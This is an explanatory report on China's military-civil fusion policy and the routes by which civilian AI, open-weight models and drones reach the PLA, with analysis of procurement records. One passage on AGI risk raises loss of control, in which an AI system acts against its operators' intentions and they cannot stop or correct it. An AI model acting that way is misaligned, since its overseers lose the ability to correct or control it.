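# China's Military-Civil Fusion and the Handling of Advanced AI

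## What military-civil fusion is, and what is claimed about China and AGI

Military-civil fusion (MCF; in Chinese 军民融合, *junmin ronghe*) is a Chinese Communist Party policy under which the civilian economy and the defence sector share technology, people, facilities and money. The Party wants both "spin-on", in which civilian technology enters weapons and command systems, and "spin-off", in which defence technology finds a civilian market. Most of the interest, inside and outside China, is in spin-on, especially of dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. In *The Role of Military-Civil Fusion in PLA Strategy*, Lee (2025) calls the approach whole-of-society because it draws in universities and ordinary industry as well as arms makers.

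Artificial intelligence has both civilian and military uses, and civilian companies build China's best models. Military-civil fusion therefore comes up in arguments about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human performance across most intellectual tasks. The worry is that a Chinese AGI would pass straight to the state and the army, and that their leaders, who never face a competitive election, would use it more ruthlessly than elected leaders would.

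### The policy and its changing name

The idea of military-civil fusion is much older than the phrase. Air University, the US Air Force's centre for military education, says in the introduction to its glossary of the Chinese terms that each generation of Party leaders has promoted some version of it. Deng Xiaoping's version, from 1978, was called 军民结合, usually translated as "civil-military integration". China then had a vast arms industry and little money to spend on arms, so Deng turned the factories over to civilian goods such as motorcycles and household appliances. Transfers therefore went mostly from military to civilian industry, which is known as spin-off. This kept plants open but brought little commercial technology into the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces.

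Chinese leaders began using the newer phrase in 2007, when Hu Jintao, then president, urged the country to take its own path of "fusion" (The Wire China, 2024). *China's Evolving Conception of Civil-Military Collaboration*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, follows the change of wording through the government's five-year plans and treats it as a sign that the strategy itself had shifted. Some of this is harder to see in English. Translators have rendered the newer phrase as "military-civil fusion", "civil-military fusion" and "military-civilian integration", while "civil-military integration" is also the general term for any country's sharing of assets between defence and commercial industry. The United States does a good deal of such sharing, and The Strategy Bridge's *In Military-Civil Fusion, China is Learning Lessons from the United States* stresses both the parallels and the differences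 between the two countries.

Xi Jinping made military-civil fusion a national strategy. Martinson (2026), in *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion*, dates this to March 2015, when Xi called on the country to "deeply implement" it. The 13th Five-Year Plan in 2016 mentioned fusion at least ten times and gave special attention to the sea, space and cyberspace. In 2017 the Party set up a Central Military-Civil Fusion Development Commission with Xi as its director, and the provinces set up their own.

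Xi seems to have last used the phrase "military-civil fusion" in public in 2019. The government's annual work report included it every year from 2014 to 2019 but not in 2020, as Ho noted at the time in *Has China gone into stealth mode with its military-civil fusion plans?* It appears in neither the 14th Five-Year Plan (2021) nor the 15th (2026). Liza Tobin, who was China director at the US National Security Council from 2019 to 2021, credits American pressure. "We made it radioactive," she told The Wire China. In November 2020, the Trump administration named 31 companies as contributors to the policy and barred Americans from buying their shares.

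Martinson argues that Beijing hid the policy rather than abandoning it, and the evidence for this is good. The Party kept the MCF strategy in its charter when it revised the document in 2022. Shandong's fusion commission was still operating in 2025. Guangdong's plan for 2021–25 has almost nothing on fusion in its main text, but an appendix lists a forthcoming provincial plan for its "deep development". Companies have been hiding the name too. The Wire China found that at least 18 listed firms backed by the state's fusion investment fund had deleted the characters for "military-civil fusion" from the fund's name in their shareholder reports or replaced them with asterisks.

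The Chinese government may have both hidden military-civil fusion and neglected it. Jamestown Foundation's *Xi Seeks to Reinvigorate Military-Civilian Integration* describes a programme of fusion demonstration zones, launched around 2018, that seemed to stall in the same years that Xi stopped mentioning the subject to military delegates.

### What the 15th Five-Year Plan contains

In March 2026 the National People's Congress, China's legislature, adopted the outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs to 2030. The outline doesn't use the phrase "military-civil fusion" (MCF), but it includes most of the policy in chapter 56, whose title translates roughly as "consolidate and enhance integrated national strategic systems and capabilities". According to a US report on China, provincial officials responsible for MCF were already using "integrated national strategic systems and capabilities"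 in place of the old term in the months before the October 2022 Party Congress, and Xi used a close variant in the main speech there.

Chapter 56 calls for the armed forces and local governments to coordinate their strategic planning and share resources. It also calls for common military and civilian standards, major infrastructure that meets defence requirements, and better "green channels", or fast-track procedures for moving the results of frontier civilian research into military use. The word "fusion" survives, but it now refers to joining "new quality productive forces" (the official term for advanced, innovation-led industry) with new kinds of combat power. The old name and the detailed plans have disappeared from public view, but the aims are still published under a substitute phrase. Martinson's claim that the whole initiative has retreated into the shadows therefore seems too strong.

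No earlier five-year plan under Xi included the green channels. In *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power*, Tang sees them as exceptional measures that hint at persistent obstacles for civilian firms. This is one position in a long dispute over how well fusion works.

Chapter 55 covers military AI. It calls for unmanned and intelligent combat forces, the means to counter such forces, more use of data, and an "intelligentized" military system. Chapter 56 does not mention AI by name.

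### AI in the policy

"Intelligentization" is the PLA's term for building AI into its weapons, command and planning. Chinese military writers describe it as the third stage, after mechanization (engines and armour) and "informatization" (networks and sensors). In this stage, machines are meant to help interpret sensor data and choose a response. How much of that choice to leave to machines is contentious. The PLA's newspaper has maintained for years that AI cannot replace commanders, but Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, doubts that this position will hold. This matters for AGI because an army that did not trust a powerful system with decisions would benefit less from having one.

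China's cabinet, the State Council, tied fusion to AI in its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, issued in July 2017. The plan's main aim was for China to become the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030, and fusion was one of its main tasks. The State Council asked for regular channels of communication between universities, research institutes, companies and the arms industry, and for AI technology to move both ways between civilian and military users. It wanted strong civilian research teams to take part in major defence AI projects, and AI to serve military purposes including command and decision-making, war-gaming and defence equipment. It also called for common technical standards and shared research platforms.

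This was a request for cooperation and included no mechanism for handing a particular company's model to the army, but it put AI close to the centre of the policy. In *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, testimony to a commission of the US Congress, Kania (2023) explains that Chinese planners have concentrated fusion on new frontiers such as AI and robotics because the American lead is least secure there.

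### The bodies involved

The Party stands above both the government and the army. The PLA is the Party's army and answers to it through the Central Military Commission, a small body that Xi chairs. The 15th plan repeats that the Party's leadership over the armed forces is "absolute" and that final responsibility rests with the commission's chairman. Xi also heads the Party, the state and the commission in charge of fusion, so China's civilian ministries and its military have the same leader.

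A few large state-owned groups make most of China's weapons. Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC) builds military aircraft, and China Electronics Technology Group (CETC) makes radar and military electronics. These two and the finance ministry are the largest shareholders in the National Military-Civilian Fusion Industry Investment Fund, which was founded in 2018 and had invested in more than 150 companies when The Wire China counted them. The arms groups are also part of the problem that fusion is supposed to solve. Jamestown Foundation's *Xi Jinping Has Further Boosted the Military-Industrial Group of China* describes the defence industry as fairly closed, with research largely confined to particular defence companies and institutes.

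Universities link the military and civilian sectors. The best known are the Seven Sons of National Defence, which have long-standing ties to the arms industry. Two are in Beijing (Beihang University and Beijing Institute of Technology), two in Harbin (Harbin Institute of Technology and Harbin Engineering University) and one in Xi'an (Northwestern Polytechnical University). The other two are Nanjing University of Science and Technology and its neighbour, Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics. All seven train engineers for both the arms groups and private employers.

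The last group in this list, private technology companies, matters most for AGI. Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and younger laboratories such as DeepSeek train large AI models, and they grew by serving consumers and businesses, without needing the PLA. Much of China's AI expertise is therefore outside the state's own groups, which already hold the expertise on missiles. Laskai identified the open question early on in *Civil-Military Fusion*, writing that China is plainly becoming a technological power, but that how it turns that into military power is "another story".

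### The claim about AGI

*Situational Awareness* (2024), a long essay on the race to AGI by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, contains the best-known statement of the claim: "Authoritarians could use superintelligence for world conquest, and to enforce total control internally." Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than any human, which Aschenbrenner expects soon after AGI. American officials had earlier made a narrower claim about fusion itself. In January 2020 Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, told an audience in Silicon Valley that Chinese companies and researchers must "under penalty of law, share technology with the Chinese military".

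Put the two together and there is an argument with three links.

1. *Transfer.* Advanced AI from China's civilian developers would reach the Chinese state and army.
2. *Restraint.* The leaders who direct it face weaker restraints than elected leaders do.
3. *Use.* Weaker restraint produces more ruthless use.

The conclusion needs all three links, and each can fail while the others hold, so the argument can be plausible at every step and still be more likely wrong than right. For illustration, someone who gave each link a 70 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give the whole chain only about a 34 percent chance (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7).

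MCF bears on whether technology is transferred to the military. Pompeo makes the boldest claim, that the transfer happens because the law compels it. Tobin is more careful, arguing that a private company in the United States can opt out of working with the military, while in China the Party is above the law and a company's technology may be used without the company's informed consent. Even if the state has the power to take technology, transfer could fail because the army cannot absorb what it gets, or gets it too late to matter.

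In Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, China catches up by building computing power faster than the United States and by stealing algorithms or finished models from American laboratories, once the Party has decided to mobilize for the race. If that is the route, the argument does not depend on fusion, and evidence that fusion works badly does not refute it. People who cite MCF as though it settled the question of a Chinese AGI also tend to miss that fusion could work well and the claim about ruthlessness could still be false.

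The usual reason given for expecting more restraint from elected leaders than from China's is that elected leaders can be voted out. Theories differ on why that prospect should change a government's conduct. China's rulers do face other dangers, including rivals in the Party and popular revolt. Situational Awareness argues that a robotic army and police force, programmed for perfect obedience to one leader, would end the risk of coups and popular rebellions. This is a serious argument, but it is not specific to China. Obedient machines would free an elected leader from the same dangers, and Aschenbrenner grants that anyone who held such power would struggle to resist using it. The argument therefore supports a fear of concentrated power in general more than it supports the claim that elections make leaders more restrained.

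People most often leave the last link unargued, but a leader whom nobody can punish for cruelty still needs a reason to be cruel. "Ruthless use" here means using AI to serve the rulers' ends while knowingly imposing grave harm on people, at home or abroad. The claim is that the Party would do this more than an elected government would with the same technology. Aschenbrenner admits that he does not know the Party's intentions and allows that it might behave responsibly abroad even with superintelligence. This part of the argument rests on how past dictators and the Party itself have behaved, which can be checked.

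The claim that China would be "ruthless" with AGI has to be checked separately for at least three groups who might be harmed. One is China's own population. The relevant record there is of domestic repression, in which the army plays little part. Police forces and censors can buy AI directly from civilian companies. The surveillance firm Hikvision, one of the 31 on the American list, serves both civilian and military customers. A government could therefore use AGI against its own citizens even if military-civil fusion had failed completely.

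Military-civil fusion bears most directly on the claim about using AGI against foreign enemies, because a government would generally need its armed forces to have AGI to use it that way. The relevant evidence is the government's record in war, which may differ from its record at home. A government might treat its own citizens gently and an enemy's without mercy, since foreigners do not vote in its elections.

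The remaining group is everyone, in any country, who is exposed to an unsafe system. The danger is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it. Ruthlessness would mean pressing ahead with a system while knowing of that risk. A civilian laboratory could lose control of a model that was never transferred to the army. It is also not obvious that elections would hold a government back. Aschenbrenner warns that China could overtake the United States by being less cautious, but he also expects that if the American lead shrank to a couple of months, the United States would "almost certainly race, no holds barred".

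## How civilian AI work reaches the Chinese military

Civilian AI can reach the PLA without state compulsion. Companies bid for military contracts for the money, professors accept defence funding, graduates take jobs with arms makers, and the PLA can download some well-known models that are publicly available. These routes provide the military with different things, from finished products to trained engineers. They also leave different kinds of evidence, so a source that documents one route well may be a poor guide to another.

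### Contracts with private firms

A private firm that wants to make military equipment has to get through a set of approvals known in China as the "four military certifications". Hamamoto (2026), in *What Are China's "Four Military Certifications" (军工四证)?*, explains them for Japanese exporters who need to know whom they are selling to. Hamamoto's employer sells screening software and so has an interest in making the subject look difficult, but the outline is clear enough:

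- *Quality.* A certificate that the firm's management system meets the military standard, GJB 9001.
- *Secrecy.* A qualification for work that touches state secrets. It rules out direct foreign investment and caps indirect foreign ownership at 20 percent. Directors and senior managers must be Chinese nationals without foreign residency, and they may not be married to anyone from outside mainland China.
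- *Production.* A licence to develop or make the weapons and equipment in an official catalogue. A firm needs the secrecy qualification before it can apply.
- *Supply.* A place on the PLA's register of equipment contractors. A firm needs this only if it delivers directly to the army, so a component maker further down the chain can do without it.

In 2014 Chinese officials admitted that the system was keeping good firms out. In *Opinions on Measures to Accelerate the Absorption of Leading Private Enterprises*, translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), they complained of "cumbersome review procedures, long approval cycles" and high thresholds for entry. They cut the licensing catalogue to 755 items in 2015 and 285 in 2018. Janes' *China launches deregulation trial for private sector defence contractors* describes a trial of lighter registration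 rules for civilian suppliers.

Firms find work on the PLA's procurement website. By 2017, China Daily had reported that the army regularly posted its needs there and invited qualified private companies to respond. According to CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List*, the PLA has openly asked for systems that recognise people by face or gait, tools that recover deleted data, and technology for making and detecting deepfakes. CSET thinks the PLA makes such detailed requests to reach commercial vendors outside the traditional arms industry.

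The PLA may publish a notice naming the winner after a competition for a contract. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, examined two years of AI-related notices and found that most of the contracts with a stated value were small. Firms bid anyway because a company that does well on a public contract can get follow-on work without an open tender, either by invitation or as the sole supplier. Margins can also be better than in the civilian market, and registered suppliers get subsidies and some prestige. Public records are therefore most complete at the start of a relationship and may not show later work. A firm whose only public contract is a small one from 2023 may have lost interest in military work or become a trusted supplier.

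The PLA usually gets a particular product. iFlytek Digital, a speech-technology company, won contracts for a speech processing and translation system and a decision-support system. Those contracts did not give the PLA everything the company's engineers know, and a contract of this kind involves far less than handing over a frontier model.

Evidence of a firm's military business also appears outside award notices. Listed companies often mention their military certifications in prospectuses and annual reports, and local governments often announce that a firm in their district has qualified. The PLA also publishes the penalties it imposes on vendors. SecurityWeek reports that researchers at Natto Thoughts found at least 21 such actions against cybersecurity vendors between 2021 and 2026, all for misconduct in bidding. A ban is good evidence that a firm was seeking military business and that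 the PLA deals with it at arm's length.

Much stays hidden, however. The licence catalogue is secret, there seems to be no public register of firms with the secrecy qualification, and listed companies can get permission to leave out the names of military customers, product models and prices. Finding no military ties in a search of public sources is therefore weak evidence that a firm has none.

### Universities and the Chinese Academy of Sciences

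The Seven Sons of National Defence universities answer to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) rather than the Ministry of Education. Murphy (2024), in *The Seven Sons of National Defense*, finds that MIIT funds them and either chooses their top officials or attends the meetings where their appointments are announced. MIIT also regulates China's ordinary telecoms and software industries, so a link to the ministry does not by itself show a link to the army. The universities' activities are better evidence of a defence connection. They have filed a growing number of joint patents with the defence industry, especially since 2010, and they take PLA contracts for both basic research and applied work. McFaul and colleagues give examples that include a decision and control system combining humans and machines, from Northwestern Polytechnical University, and a planning model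 for swarms of underwater drones, from Harbin Engineering University.

The Chinese Academy of Sciences, a huge state research organisation, also does both civilian and military research. Its Institute of Automation does civilian research on computer vision and robots. The institute also holds patents on air combat algorithms and won a PLA contract to develop AI that detects magnetic anomalies, which navies use to find submarines.

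Civilian universities' military ties are harder to assess. Tsinghua University, perhaps China's most prestigious, won a contract for software that generates virtual targets for drones. East China Normal University, which the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) had rated "low risk" in its tracker of defence links, won several contracts, including one for software that helps unmanned vehicles interpret their surroundings. ASPI has since enlarged the tracker, and *The 2025 expansion* lists partnerships with the state arms groups among the additions. The tracker is a good place to start, but a low rating is not enough to rule out defence links.

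Joint laboratories create longer-lasting ties than single contracts do. ThePrint reports that Tsinghua hosts at least eight defence laboratories, one of which works on air-to-air missiles. Many universities also have "joint construction" agreements, under which an outside body provides money and gets a say in decisions. An agreement with the State Administration of Science, Technology and Industry for National Defence (SASTIND), which manages defence research and production, is a sign of military interest. But the agriculture and health ministries have signed such agreements too, and the policy began as a way to improve universities, so a joint construction agreement is little evidence of a military link unless the partner is known.

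Graduates also carry skills into the arms industry without any contract between their university and the army. CSET's *Universities and the Chinese Defense Technology Workforce* used 2019 employment data from 45 elite universities. State-owned defence companies hired about 6,000 graduates from 29 of them and favoured those with advanced degrees. Three quarters came from the Seven Sons, and only about 1,500 came from all the other universities combined. A degree from one of the Seven Sons, such as Harbin Engineering University, is therefore some evidence of a career in defence, while a degree from a typical elite civilian university is hardly any. Sponsorship is much stronger evidence. In 2013, according to ThePrint, China's nuclear weapons programme sponsored 40 doctoral students at Tsinghua and required them to work for it after graduation.

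Joint papers and patents are the easiest evidence to count, but more than 150 Chinese universities have credentials for secret weapons work, and some of that research never appears in a journal. Murphy still argues that foreign universities should judge the project, the people and the field rather than shun whole institutions. This is sensible for something like a paper on battery chemistry whose results everyone can read, but harder to apply when a partner's other projects are secret.

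### State money and common standards

The state gives firms money through investment funds and subsidies, hoping to get useful technology back later. CSET studied PLA contracts from 2020 and found that most suppliers of AI equipment were private companies, but that many had received capital, equipment, staff or information from the state, directly or indirectly. Officials have also courted private investors. In *Implementation Opinions on Encouraging and Channeling Private Capital*, another official policy, translated by CSET, they promise to open more fields of defence work to private capital.

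Funding can be traced through shareholder lists and the notes to annual reports, although some companies have been masking the name of the national fusion fund. It is also easy to infer too much from an investment. In a letter urging the Pentagon to blacklist the drug-services group WuXi, the House Select Committee on China (2025) cited an investment by a "military-civic fusion" securities fund that carries the name of the aircraft maker AVIC. The fund's name suggests that it is a mutual fund that buys shares on the open market. If so, the purchase gave the army no access to WuXi's work. A grant tied to a military deliverable, or a fund with a seat on the board, would be much stronger evidence of a military link.

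Shared technical standards make it cheaper for a civilian firm to supply the army and for the army to use what it buys. The clearest example is GJB 9001. The current version, from 2017, is based partly on ISO 9001, the international standard for quality management, so a factory that already follows the civilian standard has less to change to meet the military one. GJB 9001 covers how a firm documents and checks its work and is not specific to AI. Chinese plans call for common standards in AI too, but there is little evidence that these have moved any AI into military use. A standard also can't help trace a particular company, because the whole industry follows it.

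### Open-weight models

Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, so an army can use one without placing an order or telling the developer. It needs computers and engineers, and usually some data of its own to fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular task).

In a June 2024 paper, six Chinese researchers from three institutions, two of them under the PLA's Academy of Military Science, described how they had turned an early version of Llama, a model from the American company Meta, into ChatBIT, a tool for military dialogue and question-answering. Dawn's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024) carries the Reuters report that made the work widely known. TechRadar's *Chinese researchers repurpose Meta's Llama model for military intelligence applications* notes that Meta's licence barred military use,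 which did not stop the researchers, and that the company disowned the project.

It is unclear how much the PLA gained. The researchers reported that ChatBIT beat some models about 90 percent as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4 but, according to OODA Loop's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, did not explain how they measured performance or say whether the tool had entered service. Chinese researchers have also complained that Llama's general-purpose training data left it weak on military strategy, according to Jamestown Foundation's *PRC’s Adaptation of Open-Source LLM for Military and Security Purposes*. Downloading a model therefore saves an army the cost of training one from scratch, but the army still has to adapt it for military use.

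ChatBIT was built on a model whose weights Meta had published, so it doesn't show that Meta works for the PLA. The same reasoning applies when PLA purchasing notices name DeepSeek or Alibaba's Qwen, since those companies also publish model weights. PLA use of a model is strong evidence of cooperation only if the army would be much less likely to use the model without the developer's cooperation. As an illustration, an analyst might start with a 20 percent estimate that a developer works with the PLA. If the developer keeps its model on its own servers, PLA use might be 90 percent likely with cooperation and 5 percent likely without it (the army could steal the model or open accounts under false names). Evidence of use should then raise the estimate to about 82 percent. If the model is popular and open, PLA use might be 90 percent likely with cooperation and 80 percent likely without it, and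 the same evidence should raise the estimate only to about 22 percent.

A company that publishes its model's weights can also help the military directly, for example by sending engineers to help an army unit install them. Showing this requires evidence of the help, such as a contract with the developer as seller or a military version that the developer never released. Often the seller is another firm that has installed the free model on its own hardware, in which case the contract is evidence about that firm.

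Any other army can also use openly released models. A few days after the ChatBIT story broke, Meta was letting American military contractors use Llama, as Fortune (2024) noted. International bodies have done little to regulate such uses, according to RSIS's *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025). When a Chinese laboratory publishes a model, the PLA's rivals can get it the same day, so the PLA gains an advantage only if it has better computers or more skill in using the model.

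Another limit for AGI is that this route depends on developers continuing to publish their weights. If a Chinese company built an AGI and kept the weights private, the army would need a contract, a theft or a state order to get it.

### Drones as a worked case

China's drone industry is the clearest example of a civilian industry supplying a military one, because drones are physical objects and some sales are on record.

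The process starts with civilian demand. The Chinese government promotes a "low-altitude economy", meaning commercial flying below a few thousand feet, and retailers such as Meituan and JD.com already deliver packages by drone. *The Air-Land Littoral* (2026), an essay by the US Army analyst Dorsel Boyer, treats this market as a developing military reserve. Whatever the market's purpose, it gives manufacturers a reason to build drones in large numbers.

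Making drones in large numbers draws in other industries. Officials in Liangping, a district of the car-making city of Chongqing, want to adapt local car and motorcycle supply chains for the work. "We are using automobile assembly lines to define drone production," the director of the district's industry commission said in *Dual-Use Sky Net* (2026), an article on the trade site ChinaTechNews. The district also has 8,000 square kilometres of airspace for testing. The director said the aims were lower costs and faster production. ChinaTechNews reasonably infers that the lines could also replace drones lost in a war.

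Meanwhile, civilian laboratories improve drone parts. *China’s Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026), from the American think tank FPRI, points to work on batteries that store more energy for the same weight, data links, defences against false navigation signals, and stealth coatings. Better batteries let both delivery drones and attack drones fly further. Boyer thinks the government's requirement that commercial drones use BeiDou, China's satellite navigation system, makes it easier for the PLA to take over civilian drone traffic networks in a crisis.

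The civilian capacity described so far is transferred to the army when a firm sells to it. JOUAV, a listed company in Chengdu with customers in 40 countries, makes vertical-takeoff drones, thermal sensors and software for processing what they record. It has also won PLA contracts, mostly for drones and related equipment. Defense One (2025) suggests that an untrained crew could fly JOUAV's products from a fishing boat and find ships beyond the horizon at night, but this possible use is weaker evidence of transfer than the contracts.

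Sichuan Tengden sold the TB-001, a medium-sized combat drone, to the PLA Rocket Force, which has flown it on reconnaissance around Japan and Taiwan. McFaul and colleagues call this one of the first known cases of a company outside state ownership supplying the PLA with a complete military system. A former deputy chief engineer at an AVIC design institute, who had helped design two fighter aircraft, founded the company in 2016, and two provincial-level governments invested in it. The sale is therefore only partly an example of civilian technology entering the military, because it also involved an arms engineer leaving a state group and selling back to the state.

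AI is used to coordinate large groups of drones. The research arm of the state electronics group CETC wrote in September 2026 that both defence and civilian customers value swarm technology, and warned against mistaking hundreds of drones in the air for combat power. *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026) reports this and state television's March 2026 demonstration of Atlas, a military system that launches a swarm from a ground vehicle. The PLA also learns what to ask for by watching foreign wars. *Learning Without Bleeding* (Lee and Bondar, 2026) traces how it turns lessons from Ukraine into new training, purchases and hardware.

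Boyer expects the sequence to end in an "aerial militia" of commercial drones that the PLA could call up for supply and surveillance, much as China has subsidised civilian ferries with decks strong enough for military vehicles. Boyer's projection runs to 2040, but the sales by JOUAV and Tengden have already happened.

The record of sales leaves out some military use of civilian technology. Soldiers use drones from DJI, the best-known maker of consumer drones, in war although the company forbids it. In 2025 an American judge, Paul Friedman, ruled that DJI's ban was "irrelevant" to whether the technology has military applications, according to Engadget's *DJI loses lawsuit over Pentagon's 'Chinese military company' list*. Friedman was surely right, but DJI drones on a battlefield are poor evidence that DJI works for any army, because an army can buy a consumer drone in a shop, much as it can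 download an open-weight model.

### Tracing a company or model to military use

Someone who reads that a Chinese company or model "has military ties" can check the claim in this order.

1. *Find the exact legal entity, by its Chinese name.* iFlytek Digital was a subsidiary of the better-known iFlytek until 2021, when iFlytek reportedly sold its stake to a group whose ultimate owners included iFlytek executives. A contract with one is not automatically a contract with the other.
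2. *Ask what moved.* It may have been a product, a person, money or a set of weights.
3. *For a model, check whether the weights were public when the army used it.* If they were, look for separate evidence that the developer helped.
4. *Search the places where traces collect.* These are award and penalty notices, annual reports, patents, local government announcements and ASPI's tracker.
5. *Look for the buyer and the end use.* A contract to clean a barracks is also a military contract.
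6. *Grade what turns up.* The weakest kinds of evidence come first in the table.

| Evidence | Strength | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| A shared city or industrial park; a fusion slogan on a website | Very weak | Almost nothing, since many civilian firms would fit |
| A general subsidy, an official award, or a fusion fund among the shareholders | Weak | The state or an investor likes the firm |
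| PLA use of an open-weight model or a shop-bought product | Weak as to the maker | The army found the product useful |
| A joint patent or laboratory with an arms group; students bound to defence work | Moderate | Real cooperation, with an uncertain end use |
| A secrecy qualification, production licence or place on the PLA's contractor register | Fairly strong | The firm sought military work and officials cleared it |
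| An award notice that names the firm and a military buyer | Strong | A sale, though the description may be vague |
| A signed contract for a named system, ideally with proof of delivery or use | Strongest | The firm supplied this system to the army |

The table leaves out inclusion on an American blacklist because its significance depends on the reason for the listing, and some reasons belong near the bottom of the table while others belong near the top. The Pentagon has to publish a yearly list of "Chinese military companies" that operate in the United States, and the D.C. Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, notes that this includes any "military-civil fusion contributor to the Chinese defense industrial base". Fortune (2026) reported that Alibaba and Baidu joined Tencent on the list in June 2026. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025), the law's categories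 of contributor include firms with military production certificates, firms that advertise on military procurement platforms, and any others the secretary of defence thinks appropriate. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) adds that the Pentagon has relied on a company's address in a fusion zone and on "Little Giant" status, an official award for promising smaller firms.

Judges have disagreed with the Pentagon about some of these listings. In 2021 a court blocked an earlier designation of the phone maker Xiaomi for lack of evidence, according to the law firm Wiley's *D.C. District Court Blocks Xiaomi Designation as "Communist Chinese Military Company"* (2021). White & Case explains that Judge Friedman upheld DJI's listing because the government had recognised it as a national technology centre and because its drones have clear military applications. DJI says the judge found no basis for the claims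 that the Party owned or controlled the company or that it had ties to MIIT or a fusion zone, according to Tom's Hardware's *DJI fervently rejects Chinese military company designation following court ruling*. McNabb (2026) reports in *Appeals Court Partially Reverses Ruling in DJI Challenge to Pentagon Designation* that an appeals court reversed part of the ruling in August 2026 but left DJI on the list. The American government's lists also differ from one another. Wisconsin Project's *Sweeping U.S. Lists Seek to Restrict Trade and Investment* compared several with similar criteria and found only 20 of 86 entities on all of them.

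Military-civil fusion creates legal pathways to civilian technology and data, but Descamps (2026), in *Open by Design, Exposed by Default*, cautions against assuming that transfer is automatic. Treating every Chinese company as an arm of the army is a common error. The PLA advertises its needs, runs competitions and bans suppliers that cheat, which it would have little reason to do if transfer were automatic.

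Private ownership does not prove that a company has no links to the military. Tengden, which does not report state ownership, sold the Rocket Force a combat drone. McFaul and colleagues call a supplier that reports no state ownership a "nontraditional vendor", but add that many of these firms almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state. Even a firm without such ties can sell to the military, since military-civil fusion was partly intended to attract private suppliers.

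## What Chinese military purchasing records show and how to read them

A few cases like Tengden's prove that private firms sell to the PLA, but not how common such sales are. The best public evidence of how common they are is the PLA's own purchasing records. An open purchase usually produces a request that describes what the buyer wants, and later an award notice that names the winner and often the price. Researchers at CSET have studied requests and award notices from 2023 and 2024. In November 2026, two US House committees added findings from more recent requests.

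### Who wins the contracts

To find out who supplies the PLA with AI, McFaul and colleagues collected public award notices from January 2023 to December 2024 and searched for Chinese keywords to find those that involved AI. They then sorted the candidates in two ways, by checking project titles against longer keyword lists and by using a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, to judge whether each purchase met their definition. When the results differed, a person read the notice and decided. This left 2,857 notices. The researchers checked some of the model's work by hand and report that it was accurate, but they give no error rate.

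Their broad definition of AI covers any purchase that "may involve" AI-enabled systems, hardware that could run them, or the collection and processing of data, but excludes medical systems. Title keywords that counted towards classifying a contract as AI include "server", "software", "data" and "simulation". Some of the 2,857 contracts are therefore probably for ordinary computing.

The notices list 1,560 winners. McFaul and colleagues examined the 338 that had won at least twice, using their websites and business registrations to sort them into state-owned enterprises, research institutions and nontraditional vendors, which report no state ownership.

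| Group | Repeat winners | Contracts | Total stated value | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | about 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

Two of the figures for state-owned enterprises are calculated from other figures in the study. The 40 is the 338 minus the other groups. The 410 comes from the total value, the average value and the share of these firms' contracts with no stated price (21 percent).

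The PLA has opened its AI purchasing to many private firms, but mostly for small jobs. Nontraditional vendors make up 72 percent of the repeat winners and won nearly half of the contracts, which supports the view that fusion is working. But they took only 26 percent of the stated money, while state-owned firms took 63 percent, which is a reason to doubt it. The average nontraditional vendor in the table won about three contracts in two years, with a total stated value of roughly $415,000. That would help a small company but hardly matter to a large technology firm.

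The larger contracts tend to go to research institutes that the arms groups own. Research institutes belonging to state-owned enterprises won 121 contracts worth $132.9 million, more than half of the state-owned total. One of them, CETC's Nanjing Research Institute of Electronic Engineering, received $5.1 million for a single big-data information system. PIESAT, a listed satellite-data company and one of the most successful nontraditional vendors, received $572,622 for a system that also combined big data with AI.

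The 72 percent figure also depends on how the researchers counted suppliers. They credited a subsidiary's contracts to its parent if the subsidiary named one, which cut the number of repeat winners from 439 to 338. CETC has dozens of institutes and hundreds of commercial subsidiaries, but it counts as one supplier with 90 contracts. This is a sensible way to find the biggest suppliers, but it probably lowers the count of state-owned suppliers much more than the count of small private ones. Shares of contracts or money are therefore safer to quote than shares of firms.

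The ownership data is also weak because it is self-reported. Tengden counts as nontraditional despite its government investors. So does iFlytek Digital, which won 20 contracts, the most of any nontraditional vendor, although its former parent has links to the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The $100.8 million in the table is therefore best read as an upper limit on the stated value of contracts that went to repeat winners with no state ties.

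The table also leaves out the roughly 1,200 organisations that won only once, which the researchers did not classify. They received about $148 million, more than a quarter of the total stated value. Nontraditional vendors' share of that total would be 19 percent if none of these one-time winners were nontraditional, and 47 percent if all of them were. The actual share is probably well above 19 percent, since small private firms seem likely to be common among one-time winners.

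McFaul and colleagues also found that nontraditional vendors won 61 percent of the contracts they bid for and state-owned enterprises won 63 percent, which they think challenges the idea that state firms face little competition. This evidence is weak, partly because, as they acknowledge, each notice lists only the three most competitive bids. A more serious problem is that the comparison covers only organisations that had won at least twice, so it leaves out every firm that kept losing. More than half of the 3,789 bidders won nothing. If most of those were small private firms, the true success rate for private bidders would be much lower than 61 percent.

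Two thirds of the nontraditional vendors were founded after 2010, and 73 of them from 2015 to 2017, when Xi was making fusion a national strategy. The timing suggests a link, but China's whole technology sector was booming in those years, and the researchers say it is unclear whether the policy is responsible.

### How much the PLA buys, and whether it is buying more

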